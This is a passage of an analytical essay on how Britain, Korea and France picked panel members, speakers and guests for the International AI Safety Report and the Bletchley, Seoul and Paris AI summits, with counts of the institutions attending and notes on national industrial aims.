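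The list has other signs of neglect, though they don't affect the totals much. It names Mary Kerema, an interim nominee in May 2024, as Kenya's nominee, although the January 2025 report names Nusu Mwamanzi from the same ministry. The log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) landing page records only one update to the names in 17 months.

Clifford had told the MPs that Britain had asked governments to nominate people without "big commercial interests", and that he expected experts from outside government, "largely academics". He thought this was important because it would let all 28 countries take part on equal terms.

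The expectation about academics was badly wrong, as officials outnumber them three to one. Academics and heads of institutes together hold only nine of the 28 filled seats. Governments chose many officials from the start, with 14 among the 30 national nominees in the interim report.

One likely reason is that panel members, besides advising the chair, have a duty under the British notice to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". A deputy head in the Swiss economics department can put the report in front of ministers more easily than a professor can. A government might also prefer to have its own employee read drafts on a sensitive subject, though no government has given that as a reason.

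Governments followed the request about commercial interests more closely, with one exception. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, who by July 2025 was also its executive deputy president. It is hard to read "big commercial interests" in a way that excludes him. Mexico's José Ramón López Portillo runs a company, LobsterTel, and the Philippines' nominee until 2025, Dominic Ligot, came from the firm CirroLytix, but Clifford might not have counted either company as a big interest.

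Britain did not object to Kitano and listed him first among the "prominent international figures" in its press release. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024) also opened with Sony. Clifford's request was not included in the written rules, which only ask for openness about contributors' interests, so it could not be enforced. This was a little awkward for Bengio, who explained in a note at the end of the interim report that he had excluded input from the private sector "to avoid conflicts of interest", even though a senior Sony executive was on the panel reviewing the draft. For the full report, he took comments from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

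Apart from Japan, governments did not use the panel to promote their countries' leading companies. The United States, China and Britain had the most prominent AI developers, but none of them nominated anyone from those companies. The United States chose a Commerce Department adviser, China a professor and Britain a chief scientific adviser. Most governments nominated people from institutions that they run or fund. This is only modest evidence about what governments want, because a seat without a vote is worth little to a company, and companies could send comments anyway.

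### The American seat

The United States had three positions on the panel in two years. Its first nominee was Saif Khan, listed in Landi's report as senior adviser to the secretary for critical and emerging technologies at the Department of Commerce. He was still the nominee in the January 2025 report, which its writers finished in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

By July 2025 the nominee was Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel for AI and technology in the same department. A lawyer is an unusual choice for a panel that comments on scientific drafts, although Italy's nominee was also a legal expert. No public source explains the change, but the Commerce Department's priorities had shifted in the meantime. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March the department's standards agency told partner scientists to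 drop "AI safety" from the skills expected of them, and that in June the department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Still, the new administration had a nominee on the panel, while Australia and the Philippines had left their seats empty.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted 30 countries on the panel in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published between editions in November 2025. Three months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed 29, with only the United States missing from the earlier panel. If the November count was up to date, the United States left during those three months, when the text must have been nearly finished.

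Bengio confirmed that the Americans had not backed the report, saying they had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The 2024 rules had no step for governments to sign anything, so declining probably meant keeping the country's name off the list of contributors. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

Observers thought the United States may have objected to what was in the report, or may have been pulling out of international commitments in general, since it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

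The general retreat fits what officials said afterwards. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (June 2026) reported that the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on frameworks for AI, though it was still talking to allies. But the Safety Report doesn't set frameworks or recommend policies, and it states that its panel endorses none, so a government with that position had little to object to in principle. An objection to the content would explain why the Americans read drafts before leaving, but leaving for that reason would be odd, because a nominee who disagreed could have had the disagreement printed. Both motives may well have contributed, and the public evidence does not distinguish between them.

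The hostility eased in at least one area. In October 2026 the administration dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The institute also staffs the Safety Report's secretariat.

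The withdrawal removed one reviewer. Researchers from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley still helped write the 2026 edition, because the chair appoints the writers and the US government had no role in choosing them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the text.

### Objections to the mandate and the chair

Britain's announcement in November 2023 gave the report a "narrowly defined scope" covering the risks and capabilities of frontier AI. This invited the same complaint as the Bletchley agenda, that a report about extreme risks would draw attention away from harms already happening. The scope also left out benefits, which matter more to many governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals in this area, reports that Pouget and Dennis wanted a UN panel to cover benefits as well as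 risks, so that as many countries as possible would take part.

Bengio used his authority over scope to broaden the mandate. He replaced "frontier AI" with "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, and the interim report had sections on bias, jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on loss of control. In his closing note he conceded that important issues were thinly covered because of the short timetable, and promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI.

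Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as subjects. He wrote that he had consulted extensively, that careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest, and that the UN's new scientific panel could handle the broader questions. The review of proposals had found that many researchers favoured this division, with the Safety Report continuing to concentrate on the risks of advanced AI. His answer is reasonable, but it means that the person who first widened the mandate later narrowed it again, with governments able only to advise. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as a co-chair of the UN panel, so he now has influence over both halves of the division.

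Another objection is that governments had too little say. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which takes the IPCC as its model, attributes the IPCC's credibility to how deeply governments were involved in selecting the experts and setting the scope. By that standard the Safety Report is weak, because one government chose one scientist and left the rest to him. The defence is speed, since Britain wanted a text within six months and got one. Even Clifford, who repeatedly compared the project to the IPCC, was visibly hesitant in doing so.

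The objection to Bengio himself is that he had campaigned on one side of the scientific dispute that Britain appointed him to summarise. The Logic published its investigation less than four weeks after his appointment. It described the open letters that he and Hinton had signed as part of a "coordinated and well-funded" international campaign to persuade governments and the public that AI threatens human existence.

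Bengio has answered critics of his views at length, and *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* presented the report as illustrating a broad diversity of views. The four signatories of the Bletchley statement support him on this, as does the interim report's summary, which states that researchers disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio also says it was important to him that Britain guaranteed the writers complete independence. A chair with LeCun's opinions would have faced the opposite complaint, and few scientists of comparable fame had stayed out of the argument.

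The British government went further and stated in 2025 that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". This was an overstatement, because Britain chose the chair and supplied much of the secretariat, government nominees commented on every edition, and the writers acted on the comments they thought justified. A claim of "no control" would have been accurate, and nobody has produced evidence that a ministry or company dictated a passage.

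Participating governments do not seem to have resented Britain's choice of Bengio as chair in 2023. By early 2025 they had agreed that Britain should keep running the secretariat until they found the report a permanent home, with Bengio as chair for another year. He also chaired the 2026 edition. A minister from the country hosting the next summit contributed a foreword to each edition: Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea, then Clara Chappaz of France, writing jointly with her British counterpart, then Ashwini Vaishnaw of India. The host countries' ministers kept contributing forewords even as the summits dropped "safety" from their titles.

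## Seoul, May 2024

A week after Bletchley, an MP asked Clifford whether the next two summits, in South Korea and France, would also be about safety. "It will be for the hosts," he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, but he added that Britain had pitched the series to both countries as the AI safety summit and that they had accepted it on that basis. Mian thought Britain had set "a lot of the tram lines" by going first. Seoul was only a partial test of how far a new host could depart from Britain's approach, because Britain co-hosted it.

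### Two hosts and a wider subject

Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024. The next day their technology ministers, Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho, co-chaired a meeting in Seoul. Britain had brought in Clifford and Black from outside government to prepare for Bletchley. This time it put two people already in government in charge of preparations, the civil servant Imran Shafi and Sunak's AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024).

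Korea also held its own event on the second day, the AI Global Forum, at the same site as the ministers' meeting. The Korean foreign ministry organised it, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, an American foreign policy think tank. The forum is therefore a better guide to what Korea wanted than the summit itself. The summit's guest list mixes the choices of two governments, and neither has explained which of them chose each guest.

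The two governments described the subject differently. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* said discussions would "focus on AI safety" and listed three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity, meaning a fair sharing of AI's benefits. Korean officials presented the addition of innovation and inclusivity as the main point. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) told the other leaders that he was hosting the meeting "to expand the scope of our discussion". The day before, one of his national security deputies, Wang Yun-jong, said participants would discuss AI's positive aspects as well as its risks, as reported by Nam (2024) in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*.

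The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists one ministerial session on safety, which drew on the interim Safety Report, and another on "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. The unions and campaigners who wrote to Sunak before Bletchley had wanted more on jobs and bias, so the second session answered part of their complaint.

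Energy use also suited Korea because its science ministry expected to use the session to present Korean plans for low-power AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The ministers' closing statement took up the idea of low-power chips, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS thought the complaint had some merit. But safety, Britain's subject at Bletchley, stayed at the top of the agenda.

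### Who was on the list

The UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), again includes organisations but no individuals. It is less than half as long as the Bletchley list.

| Kind of institution | Bletchley | Seoul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies and industry bodies | 41 | 17 |
| Governments and government agencies | 28 | 20 |
| Universities, research institutes and academies | 25 | 5 |
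| Civil society groups, think tanks and funders | 18 | 5 |
| International organisations | 8 | 3 |

The governments listed for Seoul include both hosts, while the Bletchley list left out Britain, the host. The table counts Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as a research institute for both summits, although the organisers listed it under the academic heading for Bletchley and with the companies for Seoul.

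Every kind of institution had fewer entries at Seoul than at Bletchley. Government entries fell the least, by about 29 percent, followed by company entries, which fell by about 59 percent. Among entries that were neither governments nor international organisations, companies went from about half at Bletchley to 17 of 27 at Seoul.

The UK government had listed 46 bodies under academia and civil society at Bletchley. For Seoul it listed nine:

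- **Kept:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Mila.
- **Added:** Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI models, and two Korean universities, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Seoul National University.

Apart from the Technology Innovation Institute, the other 39 were gone, including every British and American university, the Royal Society, the AI Now Institute, the Centre for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy.

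Some of those absent from Seoul may have been invited. Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024) reported three weeks beforehand that a number of important Bletchley guests had turned Seoul down. Mozilla gave no particular reason except that it was concentrating on Paris. The Dutch government had already said it would not come, and Brazil was worried about a clash with a G20 event. Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* took the "drastically reduced guest list" as a sign that interest in safety was fading. CSIS was probably closer to the truth when it explained that the hosts had billed Seoul as a "mini summit", and that attendance at those is lower.

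The cut did not disproportionately affect people worried about extinction. Two of the seven Bletchley bodies that worked mainly on extreme risks or funded such work, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, were on the Seoul list. Only one of the seven critics of the frontier focus, the Ada Lovelace Institute, was on it. Mila, Bengio's institute, was also listed, presumably because of the Safety Report. These numbers are too small to show that the list favoured those who warned of extinction, but they make an attempt to exclude them seem unlikely.

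Its best-known supporter, Hinton, told Reuters that he had been invited but had declined because an injury made it difficult to fly. It isn't clear which host invited him. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, attended and used the occasion to accuse large technology companies of drawing attention away from existential risk, according to the institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*.

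### Places for Samsung and Naver

Six organisations outside government were new to the list. Four were Korean: KAIST, Seoul National University, LG AI Research and the telecoms company SK Telecom. The other two were Humane Intelligence and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Samsung and the internet company Naver, also Korean, had already been at Bletchley. The six Korean organisations held 22 percent of the non-governmental places, close to the British share at Bletchley.

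British bodies meanwhile fell from 22 entries to two, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google DeepMind, which now shared an entry with its parent. Britain was still a host, so if it was trying to use that position to promote its own institutions, it had little success. Much of the home advantage at these events may come from geography, since a professor at Seoul National University doesn't have to travel far to a meeting in Seoul.

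The leaders' session took place by video, so geography cannot explain why two Korean businessmen spoke there. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, said his company would join international efforts to make AI safe, innovative and inclusive, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). Naver's founder, Lee Haejin, argued that the world needs many AI models that reflect regional cultures, and that this is part of AI safety. In its own account of the speech, Naver added that it would help other countries build "sovereign AI", meaning models under their own control.

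According to the British announcement, the hosts would invite a few industry leaders to report on how they were keeping the safety promises they had made at Bletchley. Nine developers had made those promises on Bletchley's second day, and neither Samsung nor Naver was among them. But the final programme also included questions about how speakers were supporting innovation and inclusivity, which both companies could answer at length. This wider agenda gave Korea's national champions a reason to appear on screen that a meeting about testing frontier models would not have.

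Samsung and Naver would have been reasonable guests at a summit in any country. Samsung is one of the largest makers of the memory chips that AI depends on, Naver had built its own large language model, and Britain had invited both to its own summit. Korea's turn as host seems to have raised their rank, from two among 40 companies to two of the few that addressed heads of government.

Companies also signed different promises at the joint events and the Korean one. On the first day, 16 companies, including Samsung and Naver from Korea, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not control its most serious risks. On the second day, Korea's science minister announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the forum, a looser promise about responsible development and sharing benefits. The Korea Times listed 14 signatories, six of them Korean: Samsung,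 Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. KT and Kakao were not on the summit's participants list.

Korean officials were open about their ambitions. In *Opening Remarks*, his speech to the forum as foreign minister, Cho (2024) called Korea "a leading producer of both AI software and hardware" and said this made it well placed to take on a special role in governing AI. Yoon had committed to making Korea one of the top three AI powers, behind the United States and China, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Donelan also said that Korea's history of technological innovation made it "perfectly placed" to lead the next round of talks.

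### Whom Korea put on its own stage

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and Cho opened the forum with speeches. After the science minister announced the pledge, two Americans, Andrew Ng and Marc Raibert, gave the keynotes. Ng is a computer scientist who taught at Stanford, helped start Google's deep learning research and became famous through his online courses. Raibert founded the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

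Cho told the audience that "we have designed the sessions", which fits CSIS's statement that his ministry organised the event. He did not explain how it chose the speakers. The foreign ministry presumably made the final choice, perhaps with advice from the science ministry, whose minister and vice minister were both on the programme.

Ng had publicly rejected the extinction warning twice in the year before the forum. The week after the May 2023 statement came out, he wrote in his newsletter piece *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction", although he respected Bengio and Hinton, who had signed the statement. That October, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he predicted that "sensationalist claims" about extinction would do serious damage. Raibert talked about robots and had no comparable public record on extinction,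 so he counts as having taken no clear position. The tally is therefore one rejection, one unclear position and no warnings.

In Seoul, Ng told governments to regulate the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, and to encourage open-source software, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng*. Yoon had made a similar case the day before, calling for innovation through "free and open research and development". Ng's views were already public, and he was an excellent choice for a ministry that wanted its main speaker to support the innovation part of the agenda. The ministry may also have chosen him because he is a celebrated teacher who draws a crowd. His invitation suggests that his views may have been a factor, but Hinton's invitation to the same two days of meetings counts against any theory that the organisers wanted only one side.

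Raibert, one of the two foreign star speakers at the forum, was in effect working for a Korean company. The carmaker Hyundai had controlled Boston Dynamics since 2021 and had financed the research institute that Raibert ran by the time of the forum. His pioneering work on walking robots would have justified a keynote regardless of this tie.

Ng is harder to classify because he could count as an academic or a businessman. The Korean press introduced him as a Stanford professor, while the captions in BTA's *South Korea AI Global Forum* (2024), a set of Associated Press photographs, list him as the managing general partner of the investment firm AI Fund.

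The afternoon was for expert sessions. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* named six speakers at the one on digital rights:

- a university president, who opened the discussion
- Korea's vice minister of science
- an official from Poland
- the chairman of the Korea Software Industry Association
- a policy lead at Amazon's Korean cloud business
- Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at Naver's cloud company.

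Half of them came from industry. All but the Polish official worked for Korean organizations or Amazon's Korean arm.

Ng's side was pleased with the Seoul summit. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article in his newsletter, reported that the discussions had covered innovation at least as much as "hypothetical risks", and that most government leaders seemed to give little credence to an AI takeover. The article was hardly neutral, but Tegmark, who wanted the opposite outcome, also complained that attention had shifted away from such risks.

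### What Britain disclosed about a later guest list

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments led to another meeting, and to an unusually direct attempt to find out how a government picks its experts. The companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. To help them do this, Britain's AI Safety Institute planned a conference in San Francisco for 21 and 22 November 2024. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, describes the event as "invite-only" in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*.

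The day after the institute announced the conference, someone sent the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology a freedom-of-information request for the selection criteria, the budget, the names of those invited or their organisations, and how others could attend. The department replied a week later, in its *Response* (2024), that the conference was mainly for employees of the companies that had signed, and secondarily for researchers in related areas "such as experts in risk modelling". Attendees would normally pay their own way. The department refused to name individuals, saying that their names were personal data, and it did not name the organisations either.

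The requester replied the next day that the department had given "merely a description" of the researchers it wanted, and that many more people fitted the description than could attend. The requester asked for the criteria for choosing among them.

On 7 October the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a fuller answer. Researchers needed past or current "high quality work" on the topics in the conference's call for submissions. The organisers had looked for hands-on experience of the technical work or of writing safety frameworks in all invitees. The conference had 90 places. The department also named 44 organisations whose researchers it had invited, under a garbled heading that called them signatories to the commitments.

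These criteria are more precise than "who have already done thinking in this area", the phrase Britain had used before Bletchley. But the department did not say who judged the quality of the work or how, and it never released the researchers' names. Anyone who wanted to attend had to write to an address at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was helping to organise the conference and was also one of the 44.

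At least ten of the 44 worked mainly on extreme risks or on controlling advanced AI, or funded that work, as one would expect at a conference about intolerable risks. They included the Centre for AI Safety, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. The department had also invited researchers from AI Now, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which were four of the seven critics on the Bletchley list.

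None of the 44 was Korean, although the conference was held because of promises made at the Seoul summit. Samsung and Naver could still send staff as signatories. KAIST and Seoul National University both had places in May but were not on the list in November, when Britain made the selection without Korea.

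## Paris, February 2025

Clifford had told MPs that the later hosts would decide what their summits were about, and France decided well before it had to pick speakers. In July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that France had "deprioritized" misuse and loss of control, Britain's two subjects at Bletchley, to promote its own ideas about governing AI. France also replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI.

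### Envoys and committees

President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the AI Action Summit as his special envoy. Five other envoys each prepared a theme: Sana de Courcelles (the future of work), Guillaume Poupard (trust), Martin Tisné (public-interest AI), Roxanne Varza (innovation and culture) and Henri Verdier (global governance). India co-chaired the summit. According to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, a steering committee with representatives from about 40 countries and international institutions met five times, and more than 700 people joined the envoys' working groups.

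These groups worked on what the summit would announce. Bouverot's team and the president's office presumably chose who appeared on stage. Five days before the opening, Bouverot told French deputies at a committee hearing that more people wanted to come than the Grand Palais could hold (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025), so the organizers had to choose among them.

According to the brochure, France invited the thousand or more guests from business and civil society "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit", and because they wanted to contribute to the debate. Taken literally, this makes agreement with the summit's aims the criterion, whereas Britain's phrase before Bletchley, "already done thinking", referred to experience. The French wording was probably just publicity language, since several well-known critics of the French approach attended.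 *Paris AI Summit summary*, by the New Zealand computer scientist Ali Knott, lists Hinton, Russell and Tegmark among the prominent people there.

France left the scientific programme to a university, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which held a conference called "AI, Science, and Society" on 6 and 7 February, just before the summit. The institute is a group of engineering schools that includes the École Polytechnique, and the conference took place on its campus outside the city. The general chair was Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley who also has a post at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. Eric Moulines of the École Polytechnique was the local chair.

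*AI, Science and Society*, from Institut Polytechnique de Paris, lists the ten members of the scientific committee, including the two chairs, with their affiliations. All ten had a post at a French institution, counting Jordan's at Inria. Seven appear under one of the "AI clusters", groups of universities and laboratories that the government had selected and supported with €360 million. With such a committee, the government could get a programme that reflected well on French research without interfering.

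The institute named the chairs without saying why it chose them. Jordan was an understandable choice, since he was famous enough to attract other famous people and already had ties to a French state institute. Jalal Fadili, a specialist in data processing, told the CNRS, the national research agency, that he represented it on the committee, so at least one seat went to an institution rather than an individual. He also said that the committee and the local organisers had put the programme together in "record time". Haste had pushed Britain towards people its officials already knew, and it may have had the same effect here.

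The conference had an openly national purpose. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' advance announcement, *AI Action Summit Conference*, said the event aimed to "strengthen France's position in AI research and innovation" and show off the work of Inria, the CNRS and the clusters.

### The speakers at Polytechnique

Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports 94 speakers across 12 plenary sessions, nine keynotes, seven symposiums and nine roundtables. More than 3,800 people attended. Correia recounts in *AI, Science, and Society* that Jordan gave one of the keynotes, but the institute's recap does not name the other keynote speakers.

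The institute publicised 15 of the speakers by name, either beforehand or in the recap. Twelve worked at universities or research institutes. The other three worked at companies: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Jean-Philippe Vert at Owkin and Bioptimus, which apply AI to biology, and Karim Beguir at InstaDeep. LeCun is among the twelve because the announcement listed his university post ahead of his job at Meta. The recap listed only the Meta job, which would make the split eleven to four. Either way, companies had a smaller share than on the guest lists at Bletchley and Seoul, as expected at an academic conference. But the institute chose which names to advertise, so the other 79 speakers may have been a different mix.

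Although the conference was meant to promote France, six of the eight headline speakers the institute announced in advance worked mainly abroad, five in the United States and one in Germany. The other two, the economist Philippe Aghion and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat, were based mainly in France. Four of the eight were French, including LeCun and the statistician Emmanuel Candès, who had built their careers in America. The committee displayed French science partly by bringing French researchers back from abroad for two days.

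The five speakers who matter most for the dispute over extinction had these places:

| Speaker | Place in the programme | Position on extinction risk before the meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | Plenary talk, fireside chat | Rejected the warning |
| Michael Jordan | General chair, keynote | No clear position |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Plenary talk, fireside chat | No clear position |
| Philippe Aghion | Talk on AI and the economy | No clear personal position |
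| Yoshua Bengio | Plenary and roundtable on the Safety Report | Signed the warning |

Most of the information about the speakers' places in the programme comes from ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers (ELLIS, 2025). Its president is Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. He and LeCun spoke consecutively, then joined Mallat and others for a fireside chat on ethics, regulation and sustainability. Bengio's session was about the first full Safety Report, published a few days earlier. LeCun and Bengio therefore both had plenary time. Of the five experts, one is counted as giving a warning, one as rejecting it and three as having no clear position.

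Aghion is the hardest to classify, because he had co-chaired a government commission whose report dismissed "horror scenarios" about AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, was near. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that Jordan called this "hype and hysteria" on the first morning. He added that AGI "will happen someday". His remarks were about how soon AGI would come, not about extinction, and he made them too late to count in the tally. But a researcher who thinks AGI is far away usually has less reason to worry about it now, and Jordan almost certainly held this view before that day.

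The programme does seem to have leaned towards scepticism about AGI. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris reported a "consensus" among the speakers that AGI did not exist and might never come about as people usually define it, which was a rather stronger claim than its own general chair had made. In the same week, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that AGI could arrive within five years, and Amodei predicted human-level AI by 2027 or, at the latest, 2030, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The speakers would not have reached that consensus if the committee had put more people with views like these on the programme.

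### Dinner at the Élysée

On Wednesday 5 February, the evening before the conference, Macron gave a dinner for scientists at the Élysée Palace. His office said the guests were LeCun and 20 other high-profile researchers, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Fortune (2025) had reported that he would host Nobel Prize winners too. ELLIS names three of the guests: LeCun, Schölkopf and Francis Bach, a French specialist in the mathematics of machine learning. All three spoke at the conference.

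The dinner's guest list would be better evidence of the president's preferences than the conference programme, because his office was the host, but 18 of the 21 names are missing. Neither account lists Bengio as a guest, but this is weak evidence that he was absent, since ELLIS was reporting on its own fellows and had no reason to mention anyone else. The dinner shows that LeCun had access to the president, though a French Turing Award winner could expect that under almost any government.

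### The Generative AI Commission

LeCun had also worked for the French government before. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee on generative AI, with Aghion and Bouverot as co-chairs and 13 other members, including LeCun. Soon known as the Artificial Intelligence Commission, it was asked to help put France at the forefront of AI and to propose changes to the national strategy within six months. The prime minister's press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth BORNE, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), lists the members and their jobs.

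At least eight of the 15 later had a role in the summit or its scientific days:

| Commission member | Job in 2023 | Role in February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure | Special envoy |
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist | Speaker, scientific days |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google | Plenary speaker, scientific days |
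| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor | Scientific committee |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Plenary speaker, scientific days |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral | Speaker, summit |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of a Paris AI research institute | Scientific committee |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership | Envoy for public-interest AI |

The remaining seven were:

- Gilles Babinet, president of the National Digital Council
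- Nozha Boujemaa of the sports retailer Decathlon
- Bernard Charlès, head of the software company Dassault Systèmes
- Luc Julia, an AI expert
- Cédric O, a former digital minister
- Franca Salis-Madinier of the trade union CFDT
- Gaël Varoquaux, a computer scientist.

A third of the commission worked for companies, two of them American. Unlike the Bletchley guest list, the commission included a trade unionist.

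The Artificial Intelligence Commission published its report, *Our AI*, in March 2024. The summary has one sentence on extinction, which says that, whatever "horror scenarios" some people put forward, "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". It then lists the dangers the members took seriously, such as reproducing stereotypes, leaking confidential information, helping with cyberattacks and disinformation, and concentrating power in a few countries or companies. The members also worried a good deal about France falling behind. They warned of "rapid economic decline" if the American lead continued, and asked for a €10 billion investment fund and €5 billion a year of public money for five years.

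Taken literally, the sentence about humanity does not contradict Bengio and Hinton. Their warning is about advanced AI, most of which did not exist in March 2024, and either could have agreed that the chatbots of that spring would not kill everyone. The phrase "horror scenarios" is harder to reconcile with their position, and it shows what the members thought of people who talked about extinction. But members did not have to agree with every sentence. The report was a "majority consensus" to which they gave only general approval, so Aghion counts as having no clear personal position.

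Some overlap was likely, because France has a fairly small number of people at the top of its AI world and the government had drawn on them twice in 18 months. Several of the eight would probably have been in Paris even without the commission, and Britain had already invited LeCun and Mistral to Bletchley. The appointments of Bouverot and Tisné as envoys, and of Bensamoun and Ryl to the committee that built the scientific programme, are more informative because they required new decisions. These four had spent six months working out how France could catch up with the United States before they helped choose the subjects and speakers of an international summit. Bouverot had also put her name to the remark about horror scenarios.

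The commission and the summit organisers both favoured open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. The commission recommended support for open developers, and Bouverot told the deputies that France was relying on open source and its own talent to compete with America and China. LeCun was one of the best-known advocates of openness, and according to the recap of the scientific days, most of the scientists there supported it too. Many academics like open-source software for reasons unrelated to French industry, so their support is weak evidence that the organisers chose them for their opinions. But it meant the organisers could invite leading academics with little risk that they would attack the national strategy.

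### Mistral and the "capital of AI"

French officials said openly that the summit was meant to help France. The digital minister, Clara Chappaz, told AFP that the summit had to establish Paris as "the global capital of AI". The Standard, which carried the interview, reported that France had chosen Polytechnique to host the scientists as a symbol of French excellence. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) used almost the same phrase about Paris as Chappaz. On the morning of the Élysée dinner, Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the summit had a clear economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. Later in the hearing she called the summit an opportunity to promote French solutions and French players.

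Korean officials had said similar things about Korea, but nobody at Bletchley or Seoul had been quite as blunt. Britain never described its summit as a way to promote British companies.

Mistral benefited most from this. The AI Action Summit brochure has several pages on France's strengths in AI and puts Mistral first in a list of "the worlds top champions", ahead of H, Hugging Face, PhotoRoom and Aqemia. Bouverot cited the company to the deputies as an example of the open-source approach. Mensch spoke at the Grand Palais and, like Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued for going faster, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

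Mistral was an obvious company to invite because it was Europe's best-known developer of large models. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI for publishing new safety commitments before the summit, and asked where Mistral's were. Companies had appeared before the leaders in Seoul partly to report on their safety promises, but in Paris a company could have a prominent place on the programme without having done much about them.

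In the same week, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts. A host that wants to announce investments on this scale needs investors and chief executives in the audience, and has some reason to avoid speakers who would tell them that AI might be catastrophic.

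France also invited prominent people from foreign companies. Altman and Amodei were on the guest list alongside Mensch, and Macron invited the founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose cheap model had just embarrassed much of the Western industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor with no obvious tie to France, gave the summit's keynote. She had not campaigned on either side of the extinction dispute and is listed in the tally as having no clear position. Stanford HAI, the institute she co-directs, summarized her speech as a call for "human-centered AI governed by science-based, pragmatic policies". This fitted Bouverot's introduction to the brochure, in which she promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". Li was well suited to a host looking for a celebrated scientist who would neither frighten investors nor sound like a lobbyist.

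### The separate safety conference

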